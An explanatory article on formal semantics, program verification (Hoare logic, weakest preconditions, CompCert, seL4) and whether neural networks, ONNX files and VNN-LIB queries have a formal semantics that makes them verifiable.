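# Formal semantics and verifiable AI behaviour: symbolic algorithms compared with learned functions

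## What is a formal semantics?

A formal semantics is a set of mathematical rules that assign one definite meaning to every well-formed expression of a language or format. Researchers developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s while studying programming languages. Using these rules, a person can determine what a program will do on untested inputs, and can sometimes prove that it will never do a particular harmful thing. Formal semantics therefore comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, especially about whether anyone can check a trained model as thoroughly as a hand-written program.

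### Syntax and semantics

The syntax of a language settles which strings of characters count as expressions of it. Its semantics settles what those expressions mean. Take a program of two lines:

```
x := 3
x := x + 1
```

In the two-line program `x := 3`, `x := x + 1`, the sign `:=` means that the value on the right is worked out and stored under the name on the left. Syntax is enough to show that both lines are well formed and that `:= 3 + x :=` is not, but not to show what x holds at the end. In ordinary arithmetic, x ends as 4. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) considers a toy computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and describes three ways it might treat a sum that is too large. If 3 + 1 has no result, the program never finishes. If the computer gives its largest number as the result, x ends as 3. If it starts again from 0 after 3, x ends as 0. The same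 program therefore has four possible outcomes, and a semantics has to specify one or state openly that the choice is left to the builder of the machine.

The same line of code can have different meanings in two programming languages. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from the software-security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of `return n + 1` in Python and C. In Python, integers grow as large as they need to. In C, the behaviour is undefined when a signed integer grows past its limit, so the value may wrap round, the program may crash, or anything else may happen. The essay reports a test in which three leading language models were asked to translate a C function containing this line into Python. All three returned the identical line, and none pointed out that its meaning had changed.

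Programming languages had exact rules for syntax before they had exact rules for meaning. In his *Retrospective* (2009), Hoare recalls a language whose definition specified the grammar rigorously but the meaning only informally, although the meaning mattered more. He hoped to make the meaning rigorous with axioms, as Euclid had done for land measurement.

### Three ways to give a meaning

The assignment `x := x + 1` shows how the three classical styles of semantics differ. Suppose x holds 7 beforehand and integers have no upper limit.

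**Operational semantics** describes the steps of an idealised machine. Aceto, Fokkink and Verhoef (1999), in *Structural Operational Semantics*, define it as a semantics that spells out how programs compute stepwise and how they may transform the state, and they credit John McCarthy with early advocacy of it. Gordon Plotkin gave the style its standard form in lecture notes of 1981. The machine starts from a pair, the command still to run and the current memory, and rules license each move:

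```
x + 1   becomes   7 + 1      (look up x in memory)
7 + 1   becomes   8          (add)
x := 8  becomes   a memory in which x is 8, and nothing is left to run
```

One rule covers every assignment. If the expression e evaluates to the number m in memory σ, then running `v := e` in σ ends in the memory σ[m/v], which is σ with v set to m.

**Denotational semantics** drops the steps and assigns each command a mathematical function. The founding text is by Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, who wanted a correspondence between programs and mathematical objects that owed nothing to any particular implementation. For them the meaning of a command is a function from states of the system to states. Writing ⟦c⟧ for the meaning of a command c, the assignment comes out as

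⟦x := x + 1⟧(σ) = σ[σ(x) + 1 / x]

This function takes any memory and returns the same memory with x increased by one. Two functions that agree on every argument are the same function, so `x := 1 + x` has the same meaning, and so does `x := x + 2; x := x − 1`.

Scott and Strachey introduce the method with binary numerals, which are simpler than programs. A numeral is a string of marks that denotes a number. Four equations define what each numeral denotes: the numeral 0 denotes zero, the numeral 1 denotes one, putting a 0 at the end of a numeral doubles its value, and putting a 1 at the end doubles the value and adds one. Reading 1101 from the left gives 1, then 3, then 6, then 13. The four equations cover infinitely many numerals because the value of a long numeral depends only on its last digit and the value of the shorter numeral before it. A semantics is compositional when, as here, the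 meaning of a whole comes from the meanings of its parts. Commands can be treated the same way, with `c; d` denoting the function for c followed by the function for d. The two-line program at the start therefore denotes "set x to 3, then add one", a function that takes every memory to one in which x is 4.

**Axiomatic semantics** gives the meaning of a command through what is true before and after it runs. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached logical propositions to the arrows of a flowchart and proposed that standards for proofs about programs could themselves define a language, independently of every processor for it. Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text. He wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes, provided that it does finish. His axiom for assignment works backwards. To find what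 must hold before `x := x + 1` so that some statement holds after it, replace x by x + 1 in that statement. If the goal is x = 8, the requirement is x + 1 = 8, which is to say x = 7. Thus

x = 7 {x := x + 1} x = 8

Floyd's rule works forwards and gives the same result. Under it, there was an old value equal to 7, and the new value is one more than the old. In his Collège de France lecture *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) counts these two papers and Alan Turing's "Checking a large routine" (1949) as the three articles that began this line of work.

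The styles suit different jobs. Operational rules are close to a recipe for building an interpreter, denotational equations make it easy to show that two programs are equivalent, and axioms can be used directly in proofs. Axioms also let a language designer deliberately leave a question open. For example, Hoare's basic axioms for non-negative integers hold under all three treatments of overflow, and a designer can settle the question by adding an axiom such as "the largest number plus one is zero".

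### Specification, verification and testing

A semantics determines what a program does. Whether that is what anyone wanted is a separate matter, and it needs a second text. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, written separately from the system itself. For the one-line program

```
if x < 0 then y := 0 else y := x
```

a specification might be: for every integer x, the final y is the larger of x and 0.

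Verification means proving that a system meets its specification on every input the specification covers. Here the proof has two cases, which together cover every integer. If x is negative, the program stores 0, which is the larger of x and 0; otherwise it stores x, which is at least 0. The proof applies to a running computer only if the computer executes `<` and `:=` as the semantics prescribes. The parts and assumptions a proof depends on in this way are its trusted base.

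Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and checking the outputs, for instance trying the program on −5, 0 and 12. Suppose an edit makes it store −1 when x is 4711. The three tests still pass. If x is a 32-bit integer, it has 4,294,967,296 possible values, and the program is wrong on one of them. In 1969, Hoare described how programmers ordinarily try a reasonably wide variety of cases, fix what fails, and then believe that the program will always work.

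Programs called verifiers carry out verification automatically or check proofs that someone else supplies. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. One that reported "proved" after three successful runs would be unsound, as the 4711 case shows. A verifier is complete if it proves every true property it is given, provided it has enough time. A tool that stops without an answer on any program containing a multiplication may be sound, but it is incomplete. Floyd drew the same distinction for his semantic definitions, using the idea of a counterexample: starting values for which the statement before a command is true but the statement after it turns out false. He required that nothing passing a definition's test have a counterexample, which he called consistency, and he regarded completeness as preferable but not always possible.

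### Learned functions

The one-line program above is a symbolic algorithm, a procedure that somebody wrote as explicit rules, programs, tables or logical formulas in a language with a defined meaning. A learned function is an input-output mapping whose numerical parameters were fitted to data rather than written by a person. People choose the general form of the mapping. A training procedure then runs it on examples, measures the error, changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps many times.

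The usual form is a neural network. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, defines one as a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed function f, in symbols f(Ax + b), where A holds the weights and b the constants. The output of one layer is the input of the next. A common choice for f is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. (The one-line program computes ReLU for integers.)

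Bollig gives two networks with the same shape: two inputs, a layer of three ReLUs, one output. The weights of the first are all 1, −1 or 0, and it computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

For the inputs 3 and 2 this is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, and algebra shows that the network always returns the larger of its two inputs. The second network has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), all close to the larger input. The error is greater on (4, 1000), where the same calculation gives about 997.25. This network has thirteen parameters, counting the constants, whereas networks in practical use can have millions.

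Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are learned functions on text. For a given passage, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and a surrounding program picks one, often at random, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. A system is repeatable, or deterministic, if it always gives the same output for the same input.

### Three separate questions

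Arguments about whether a system "has a meaning" often run together three questions. Consider a hospital monitor with the rule

```
if temp > 38 then alarm := 1 else alarm := 0
```

What does it compute? The semantics of the language answers this completely: alarm becomes 1 exactly when the stored number exceeds 38.

The semantics of a programming language does not determine what a program ought to compute. If the ward's policy is to raise the alarm at 38 degrees or above, a rule that gives no alarm at exactly 38 is wrong, but studying the language would not reveal the error because the policy is not part of the language. Similarly, Hoare's method can establish that a program does what its user intends only if someone can describe those intentions rigorously. For some tasks that is very hard. Bollig gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures, because anyone who could write down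 precisely when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network.

A rule's formal semantics does not determine what its symbols stand for in the world. In the alarm rule, the name `temp` suggests a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius. If the sensor reports Fahrenheit, a healthy patient at 98.6 sets off the alarm, and if the sensor has slipped onto the bedsheet, `temp` records the temperature of the bedsheet. In both cases the rule still computes what its semantics prescribes, and it may also satisfy its written specification. Symbolic methods face this difficulty wherever their inputs do not arrive as symbols. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), which argues that general intelligence requires exact learning, notes that when the input comes from sensors or as ordinary prose, someone has to train a separate system to translate it into symbolic form and back.

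### The thesis

One thesis about AI, which draws on all of these notions, is that symbolic algorithms can be verified because they have a formal semantics, whereas learned models have none and so cannot be verified, even when they are repeatable. If this is right, it directly affects certification, in which an authority formally accepts, on stated evidence, that a system is fit for a regulated use.

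Several recent writers defend a similar view. An essay from Trail of Bits compares language models with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler must preserve the meaning of what it translates, and any unintended change of meaning is a bug in the compiler, whereas a language model offers no such guarantee. That essay relies heavily on determinism, while *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a blog essay, emphasizes semantics instead. It notes that the Java language specification gives programmers 892 pages of assurances, while a prompt to a language model comes with none, so nobody knows any property of the resulting code before inspecting or testing it.

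*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness in neural constraint reasoning, applies a similar argument to the checker. A language model may propose a proof, but if another learned model judges it, soundness becomes probabilistic, and the paper argues that even strong learned judges accept wrong answers too often for certified use. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), on systems that combine neural networks with symbolic parts, makes the argument more cautiously. It says that the requirements on deep networks are "notoriously difficult to check" and that symbolic approaches to assurance will remain essential.

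The thesis makes three independent claims: that a formal semantics is what makes verification possible, that learned models lack one, and that repeatability does not make up for the lack. Bollig's lecture notes conflict with the conclusion. He says a neural network is not a program in the usual sense, because training produces it, but it follows a precise sequence of instructions as a program does and can in principle be formally verified.

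## How does a formal semantics make proof possible?

A formal semantics turns a question about what a program will do into a question about whether a formula is true. In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra introduced a mechanical method for this conversion. It starts from the condition that should hold when a program finishes and works backwards to the least restrictive condition on the starting memory that guarantees this result, which he called the weakest precondition. If every possible starting memory satisfies it, the program meets its specification on every input.

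### A complete proof

This program limits a number to at most 10, an operation that programmers call clamping:

```
if x > 10 then y := 10 else y := x
```

Here x can be any integer, and the property to prove is that y ≤ 10 at the end. Let wp(c, R) stand for the weakest precondition of the command c when the condition R should hold afterwards. The proof needs two rules. The rule for assignment is Hoare's axiom: to find wp(v := e, R), replace v by e in R. The rule for a conditional is

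wp(if b then c else d, R) = (b ⇒ wp(c, R)) and (not b ⇒ wp(d, R))

The arrow means "implies", and an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

For the branch `y := 10`, replacing y by 10 in y ≤ 10 gives 10 ≤ 10, which is true whatever x is. For the branch `y := x`, the replacement gives x ≤ 10, which is false for many integers. The conditional rule joins the two results:

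(x > 10 ⇒ 10 ≤ 10) and (not x > 10 ⇒ x ≤ 10)

The left implication holds because 10 ≤ 10. The right one holds because an integer that is not greater than 10 is at most 10. The formula is therefore true for every integer x, which completes the proof.

Each step of the proof relies on the semantics. Replacing y by 10 is legitimate because `y := 10` changes only y. The conditional rule relies on the test leaving the memory unchanged and on exactly one branch running. The last step relies on what `>` and `≤` mean for integers. It would fail for floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, because they include a value called NaN ("not a number"), the result of dividing zero by zero. Both NaN > 10 and NaN ≤ 10 are false, so if x is NaN, the program takes the else branch and stores NaN in y, and y ≤ 10 is false at the end. The same program text therefore has the property only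 under the integer semantics.

The calculation is also useful when a program is wrong. Suppose a programmer types `x > 11` by mistake. The formula becomes

(x > 11 ⇒ 10 ≤ 10) and (not x > 11 ⇒ x ≤ 10)

which is true for every integer except 11. The weakest precondition is then x ≠ 11, and it identifies the one bad input exactly.

### Loops and invariants

Loops are harder, because the text of a loop usually does not show how many times it will run. Here is another way to clamp a number:

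```
y := x
while y > 10 do y := y − 1
```

If x is 13, y goes through 13, 12, 11 and 10, and the loop stops after three passes. If x is a million, it makes 999,990 passes. A proof has to cover every number of passes with one argument, and it does so with an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and that each pass leaves true. A suitable invariant here is min(y, 10) = min(x, 10), where min is the smaller of two numbers. It takes three checks to use it:

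- Before the loop, `y := x` has just run. Replacing y by x in the invariant gives min(x, 10) = min(x, 10), which is true.
- A pass happens only if y > 10, so y is at least 11 and y − 1 is at least 10. The smaller of y and 10 is 10 both before and after the pass, so the invariant survives.
- The loop stops only when y ≤ 10, and then min(y, 10) is y itself. The invariant therefore gives y = min(x, 10).

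This result is stronger than y ≤ 10, which the useless program `y := 0` also satisfies. It again depends on x being an integer. Starting from 10.5, the loop would end at 9.5, but the right answer is 10.

The three checks show that the answer is right if the loop finishes. It does finish, because y − 10 is a positive integer whenever a pass begins and each pass reduces it by one, which cannot go on for ever. Checking an invariant is routine, but finding one takes some insight, and in practice the programmer often has to supply it.

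### Building large proofs from small ones

Suppose the clamp is followed by `z := 2 * y`, and the goal is z ≤ 20. The rule for two commands in sequence is

wp(c; d, R) = wp(c, wp(d, R))

Working backwards through the new line gives 2 × y ≤ 20, or y ≤ 10. The earlier proof showed that the clamp guarantees this, so the goal follows without re-examining the clamp's code. A programmer could replace the clamp with the loop version and keep the proof about `z := 2 * y` unchanged.

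This works because the semantics is compositional. The meaning of `z := 2 * y` depends on the value of y and not on how y got that value. Software engineers apply the same idea to procedures. They prove once that a procedure meets its specification, then use only the specification in every proof about a program that calls the procedure.

Splitting a specification into separate modules can greatly reduce the effort of verification. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, an overview of a verified operating-system kernel, reports that this effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification of 100 units takes 10,000 units of effort, while ten separate modules of 10 units take 100 each, or 1,000 in total. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original.

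Proofs about the parts of a system also do not prove that the whole system is correct unless someone has specified what the whole must do. In a keynote abstract for the seL4 project's 2026 summit, Anjana Rajan argues that each component may behave exactly as proven while the system remains unpredictable. In the small example, if a later command also needed y to be at least 0, the proof that y ≤ 10 would not help. The sequence rule would expose the gap only if someone had written down a goal for the complete program.

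### CompCert, a verified compiler

A proof about source code covers the program a person wrote, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler made from it. CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, comes with a proof about this translation. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote it using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. CompCert translates in passes through several intermediate languages. Each language has its own formal semantics, each pass has its own proof, and the proofs join end to end like the two small ones above.

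The resulting theorem is called semantic preservation. If CompCert compiles a source program to machine code without reporting an error, and the source program has no undefined behaviour, then the source program's semantics permits every observable behaviour of the machine code. So a property proved from the source code, such as y ≤ 10, also holds for the machine code. The theorem does not cover source programs with undefined behaviour, and it does not guarantee that the compiler accepts every program it should.

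A large experiment in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) shows how much difference the proof makes in practice. The team built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared a number that summarised the program's final variables. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it was probably wrong. This method also depends on semantics, because a disagreement between compilers is evidence of a bug only if the program has a single correct result. Csmith therefore had to avoid or neutralise all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour (where a compiler may choose among several options) listed in the 1999 C standard.

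Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. Turning off optimisation is a common precaution, but 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even then.

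CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Six were in its front end, which reads and interprets the source code and which the proof did not yet cover. One of these made a function return the wrong result when checking whether −1 is less than or equal to 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from the formal semantics of the PowerPC processor. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, a number that does not fit in the instruction's 16-bit field. The semantics omitted this limit because the developers had assumed that the assembler, which turns instructions into binary, would catch such values, as it did here.

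Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, where optimisation takes place, though they had found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. Csmith mainly tested the middle end, so it was a demanding test of the verified part. It did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the experiment gives no evidence about those. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front-end steps that had gone wrong. CompCert is still in use, and the company AbsInt sells it.

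### seL4, a verified kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. If it fails, every program on the machine can fail. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers moved everything they could, including file systems and device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. According to Heiser, seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

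The central theorem about seL4 is functional correctness, which means that the C code behaves only as its specification prescribes. According to the seL4 project, this excludes whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows and null-pointer dereferences. Further proofs about the specification show that a correctly configured kernel stops one application from changing another's data, interfering with its access to resources or learning its information without authorisation. Because the code implements the specification, these security properties also hold for the code.

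The seL4 developers compile the kernel with GCC, which, unlike CompCert, has no correctness proof. A separate set of tools then proves that the binary GCC produced matches the C code as the kernel's proof interprets it. On processors where this check is available, nobody has to trust GCC. The developers care about only one program, so they do not need a theorem about everything GCC might compile.

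The first proof of functional correctness, finished on 29 July 2009, took 11 person-years without counting reusable tools. Heiser gives its size as 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, and the collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines. He says the effort was no greater than for high-assurance software built by traditional methods, but that only a component with many users can justify it. The effort required may now be falling, since Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

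The proofs hold under assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- The assembly code is correct. This is code written directly as processor instructions, and the Arm version has about 340 lines of it.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations, and this work has no effect on the kernel's other behaviour.
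- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel properly and leaves it in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel.
- The developers found all the conditions under which the kernel's own use of virtual memory is safe. The proof assistant checked the conditions they listed, but could not check that the list was complete.
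- For the proof about secrets only, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers know this to be untrue, because the model leaves out timing.

They also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, checked the proof correctly. They consider errors there much less likely.

The project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, although people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the developers' own account, but it matches the pattern in CompCert. The developers still run hundreds of tests for each change, partly to test the unverified code and partly to check that the specification describes the kernel they meant to build.

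Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification effort, reports that in June it completed the functional correctness proof, for RISC-V processors, of a version of the kernel that lets safety-critical and less critical tasks share a processor. In August it completed the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm. As of March the proofs covered only a single processor core, and work on several cores was in progress. The kernel is already in commercial use, for example in electric cars from NIO.

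### Why proof stays difficult

An exact semantics does not guarantee that anyone can answer a question about a program. Consider this loop, in which n starts as a positive integer:

```
while n > 1 do
  if n is even then n := n / 2 else n := 3 * n + 1
```

Starting from 6, n becomes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. The meaning of every command is clear, but mathematicians have been trying since the 1930s to determine whether the loop stops for every starting value.

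Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that the difficulty is general. It states that if a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

A short argument shows why this is so for the property "the program never finishes with y greater than 10". Take any program P that needs no input, and put one more command after it:

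```
P; y := 11
```

If P runs for ever, the combined program never finishes, so it has the property. If P finishes, the combined program ends with y equal to 11 and lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property for all programs would therefore also decide whether any given P finishes, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The same construction shows that no verifier for this property can be both sound and complete on all programs. If one existed, we could run it on the combined program while also running P. Either P would finish or the verifier would eventually prove that P never does, so we would again have a general way to decide whether programs finish.

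Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular one. The proof for the clamp took a few lines. For programs without loops that only add and compare integers, algorithms can settle every question of this kind. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle a tool could examine them all, but one kilobyte of memory alone has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Verifiers therefore work on restricted languages, rely on human guidance, or sometimes stop without an answer. The seL4 proof relied mainly on people, who spent years guiding the proof assistant.

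### Do proofs apply to machines?

Two well-known objections accept that such proofs are possible but question their value. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after other people have read its proof, simplified it and used it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such proofs are long and tedious and matter to few people. They also argued that the specifications of real systems are long, complicated and constantly changing.

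The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. A proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine, where the rules hold by definition, but a physical computer is a causal system, and only observation can show that it follows those rules. On this view, the most anyone can prove about a running computer is that it will behave correctly if certain claims about the machine are true.

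Proof assistants answer part of the 1979 objection, because people no longer have to read every step of a proof. The correctness of Isabelle/HOL's proofs depends on only a small amount of its code, and a separate small program can recheck them. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, so the objection still applies to those. Heiser acknowledges that users' expectations of a system are informal, so nobody can prove that a specification captures all of them. This problem is far more serious for tasks learned from examples.

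The usual reply to Fetzer accepts his conclusion and states the conditions under which a proof holds. The seL4 developers write that mathematical proof "is proof as long as it talks about formal concepts" and that a system can still fail where its assumptions do not hold in reality. The kernel's theorems do not cover a faulty chip or a cosmic ray that changes a memory cell. The developers respond with the list of assumptions above, the kernel's trusted base, which replaces a vague doubt about the whole system with a few specific claims that engineers can test, review or later prove. The list can also get shorter. The original verification paper, Klein (2009), still had to assume that the compiler was correct.

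Publishing a trusted base does not ensure that its assumptions are true. In July 2026 the seL4 project (2026) fixed a fault that could crash the kernel on older 32-bit Arm processors. When a program requested cache maintenance on memory, the kernel did not check that the memory was still mapped. The fault was present in all previous versions, including verified ones, because correct cache maintenance was one of the proofs' assumptions. The theorems were not false, since they are conditional on those assumptions, but a user's system could still have crashed. For the later release 17.0.0, the project audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover, and fixed a number of problems there and in unverified configurations. The auditors did not have to examine the verified C code.

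## Do neural networks lack a formal semantics?

The claim that learned models have no formal semantics could be about several different things. It is false of the arithmetic a trained network performs, partly true of the file format that stores the network, and largely true of both the weights and intermediate values inside it and the prompts people type into a language model.

### The arithmetic of a network

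Suppose someone trains a small network to limit numbers to at most 10, and training ends with this function:

y = x − 0.99 · ReLU(x − 10)

The network has a single ReLU and a skip connection, which passes the input straight to the output. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.99, it would be an exact clamp. With 0.99, it maps 7 to 7, 13 to 13 − 0.99 × 3 = 10.03, and 1000 to 19.9.

The meaning of the network follows from the meanings of its parts. The first part takes x to x − 10, the second applies ReLU, and the third subtracts 0.99 times the result from x. If x is at most 10, ReLU returns 0 and y = x. If x is greater than 10, ReLU returns x − 10 and y = 0.01x + 9.9. These two cases cover every real number, so the network denotes one definite function. It can also take the form of a program:

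```
h := x − 10
if h < 0 then h := 0 else h := h
y := x − 0.99 * h
```

Dijkstra's weakest preconditions work here as they did for the hand-written clamp. Take the goal y ≤ 11. Working backwards through the three lines gives

(x < 10 ⇒ x ≤ 11) and (x ≥ 10 ⇒ 0.01 × x + 9.9 ≤ 11)

The left implication is always true, and the right one fails only when x exceeds 110, so the weakest precondition is x ≤ 110. For the original goal, y ≤ 10, the same calculation gives x ≤ 10. This proves that the network violates its specification on all inputs above 10, the only ones a clamp is supposed to change.

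Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, a set of lecture slides, rewrites a larger network in the same way. With a and b for the two inputs, the program is:

```
h1 := −0.31 * a + 0.99 * b − 0.63
h2 := −1.25 * a − 0.64 * b + 1.88
if h1 < 0 then h1 := 0 else h1 := h1
if h2 < 0 then h2 := 0 else h2 := h2
k1 := 0.40 * h1 + 1.21 * h2
k2 := 0.64 * h1 + 0.69 * h2 − 0.39
if k1 < 0 then k1 := 0 else k1 := k1
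if k2 < 0 then k2 := 0 else k2 := k2
u := 0.26 * k1 + 0.33 * k2 + 0.45
v := 1.42 * k1 + 0.40 * k2 − 0.45
```

The last line returns one of two labels, depending on the result. If a and b are both 1, h1 is 0.05 and h2 is −0.01, which the conditional replaces with 0. Then k1 is 0.02, k2 becomes 0, and the program ends with u = 0.4552 and v = −0.4216. A trace is a record of all the steps of such a run. Urban defines the meaning of a network M, written ⟦M⟧, as the set of all its complete traces. A property is the set of meanings that have it, and verifying M means proving that ⟦M⟧ belongs to that set. Stability, for example, is the property that every trace starting within a chosen distance of a given input ends with the same label.

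*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal semantics for practical kinds of network in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A network is a graph of operations without cycles. Each operation has a mathematical definition, and the graph denotes the function computed by evaluating the operations in order. The same graph can be interpreted over different kinds of number. Over the real numbers, the learned clamp takes 13 to 10.03. Over intervals, the input [0, 20] gives [−10, 10] after the subtraction, [0, 10] after ReLU and [−9.9, 20] at the end. This final interval contains all the true outputs, but it is much too wide, because they lie between 0 and 10.1.

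The definitions of George and colleagues include attention, the central operation of language models, in which each position in a text receives a weighted average of values from other positions:

Attn(Q, K, V, M) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the text, d is the width of Q and K, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. M is a mask that rules out certain positions, such as later words in the text. Because the mask is part of the definition, a network with the wrong mask counts as a different function. One step of a language model, which maps a passage of text to a probability for each possible next fragment, therefore also has a definite meaning. The framework does not verify the fast graphics-card code that carries out these operations. George and colleagues treat that code as an outside component, explicitly separated from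 the proofs.

Neural networks have a formal semantics in a stronger sense than merely denoting functions, which even a table of random numbers does. A few fixed rules give the meaning of every network built from the same operations, just as four equations give the value of every binary numeral, and these rules make proof possible. They are simpler than the rules of most programming languages, because an ordinary feed-forward network has no loops and therefore always terminates.

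### The file that stores it

A verifier usually reads the network from a file rather than a formula, typically in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. An ONNX file contains the trained weights and a graph whose nodes name operators such as addition, ReLU or convolution.

ONNX publishes a document, written in English, as the "normative specification of the semantics of ONNX". Its rules for the graph as a whole are fairly exact. The graph must have no cycles, each value must have exactly one definition, and a model used for prediction represents a function that keeps no state except that of any random-number generator. Once an operator is published as stable, later versions of its operator set must not change its meaning.

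The description of individual operators is weaker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that in September 2024 the documentation explained convolution in one sentence: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". (A tensor is an array of numbers.) The documentation referred readers to software libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch for details of this and other operators.

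"Convolution" can refer to more than one function. Suppose the input is 1, 2, 3 and the filter is 1, 0. Machine-learning libraries slide the filter along the input and add up the products, which gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 and then 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. In mathematics, convolution reverses the filter first, and the results are 2 and 3. Engineers know which version the libraries use, but anyone writing a proof has to specify it.

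Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that ONNX lacks a formal semantics, while *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes ONNX as having a mathematical semantics that meets the paper's first objective "more or less". Both descriptions are fair, because ONNX's official semantics is written in prose, some of it close to mathematics and some of it vague. The standards for C and Java are also mostly prose, and CompCert's developers had to write their own formal semantics for the subset of C that it compiles.

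Exporting a network to a file can also change the network. George and colleagues note that some export tools run the model on a sample input and record the operations it performs. If such a tool runs the hand-written clamp, `if x > 10 then y := 10 else y := x`, on x = 3, it records only `y := x`. A verifier could then prove many true statements about the file without showing what the original program returns when x = 13.

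#### VNN-LIB 2.0

The question put to a verifier needs a semantics too. Most researchers in this field write their questions in a language called VNN-LIB, and send each question to a verifier with an ONNX file. In version 2.0, apart from a line giving the version, a question about the learned clamp looks like this:

```
(declare-network clamp
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
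(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 110.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 11.0))
```

The query is a search for a counterexample, an input between 0 and 110 with an output greater than 11. If none exists, the network satisfies y ≤ 11 on that range.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, find four faults in version 1.0 of the language:

- It had no formal syntax, so developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants.
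- It could describe only one network with one input and one output. To show that a larger input never gives a smaller output, for example, a query has to compare two runs of the same network. Users got round this by merging copies of the network into one file, but then the file they verified was not the one they deployed.
- It had no type system, so a user could not state whether the numbers were real numbers or the rounded numbers of a computer. Many verifiers assume real numbers, although deployed networks round.
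- It had no formal semantics, meaning no definite procedure for turning a query into a mathematical problem. Nobody could therefore prove that a verifier answered its queries correctly.

Designers of other query languages had already solved problems like these, but queries in those languages contain everything the verifier needs. A VNN-LIB query refers to a separate ONNX file, so its meaning depends on the meaning of that file. ONNX had no formal semantics, and it kept changing.

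Roy and colleagues address this with a "network theory", their term for a list of what a file format must supply before a query about its files can have a meaning. The format must define its number types, its arrays, its models and a way to refer to the output of any node. It also needs rules for deciding which type a number, array, model or node output has, and when two models have the same structure. Its semantics must specify the set of values each number type stands for, the mathematical array each stored array represents, the meaning of comparison and arithmetic, and the function a model computes for each node output. For the learned clamp, that function is x ↦ x − 0.99 · ReLU(x − 10).

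Given a network theory, a query is true of a set of models if some assignment of input arrays makes all its assertions true. When ONNX changes, only the network theory has to change. By using the type `real` in the example above, the user allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network, which uses rounded arithmetic.

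This gives VNN-LIB an exact definition except for the meaning of the network, which someone must define for each version of ONNX. Until then, two verifiers that interpret a query in the same way can still interpret the network it refers to differently.

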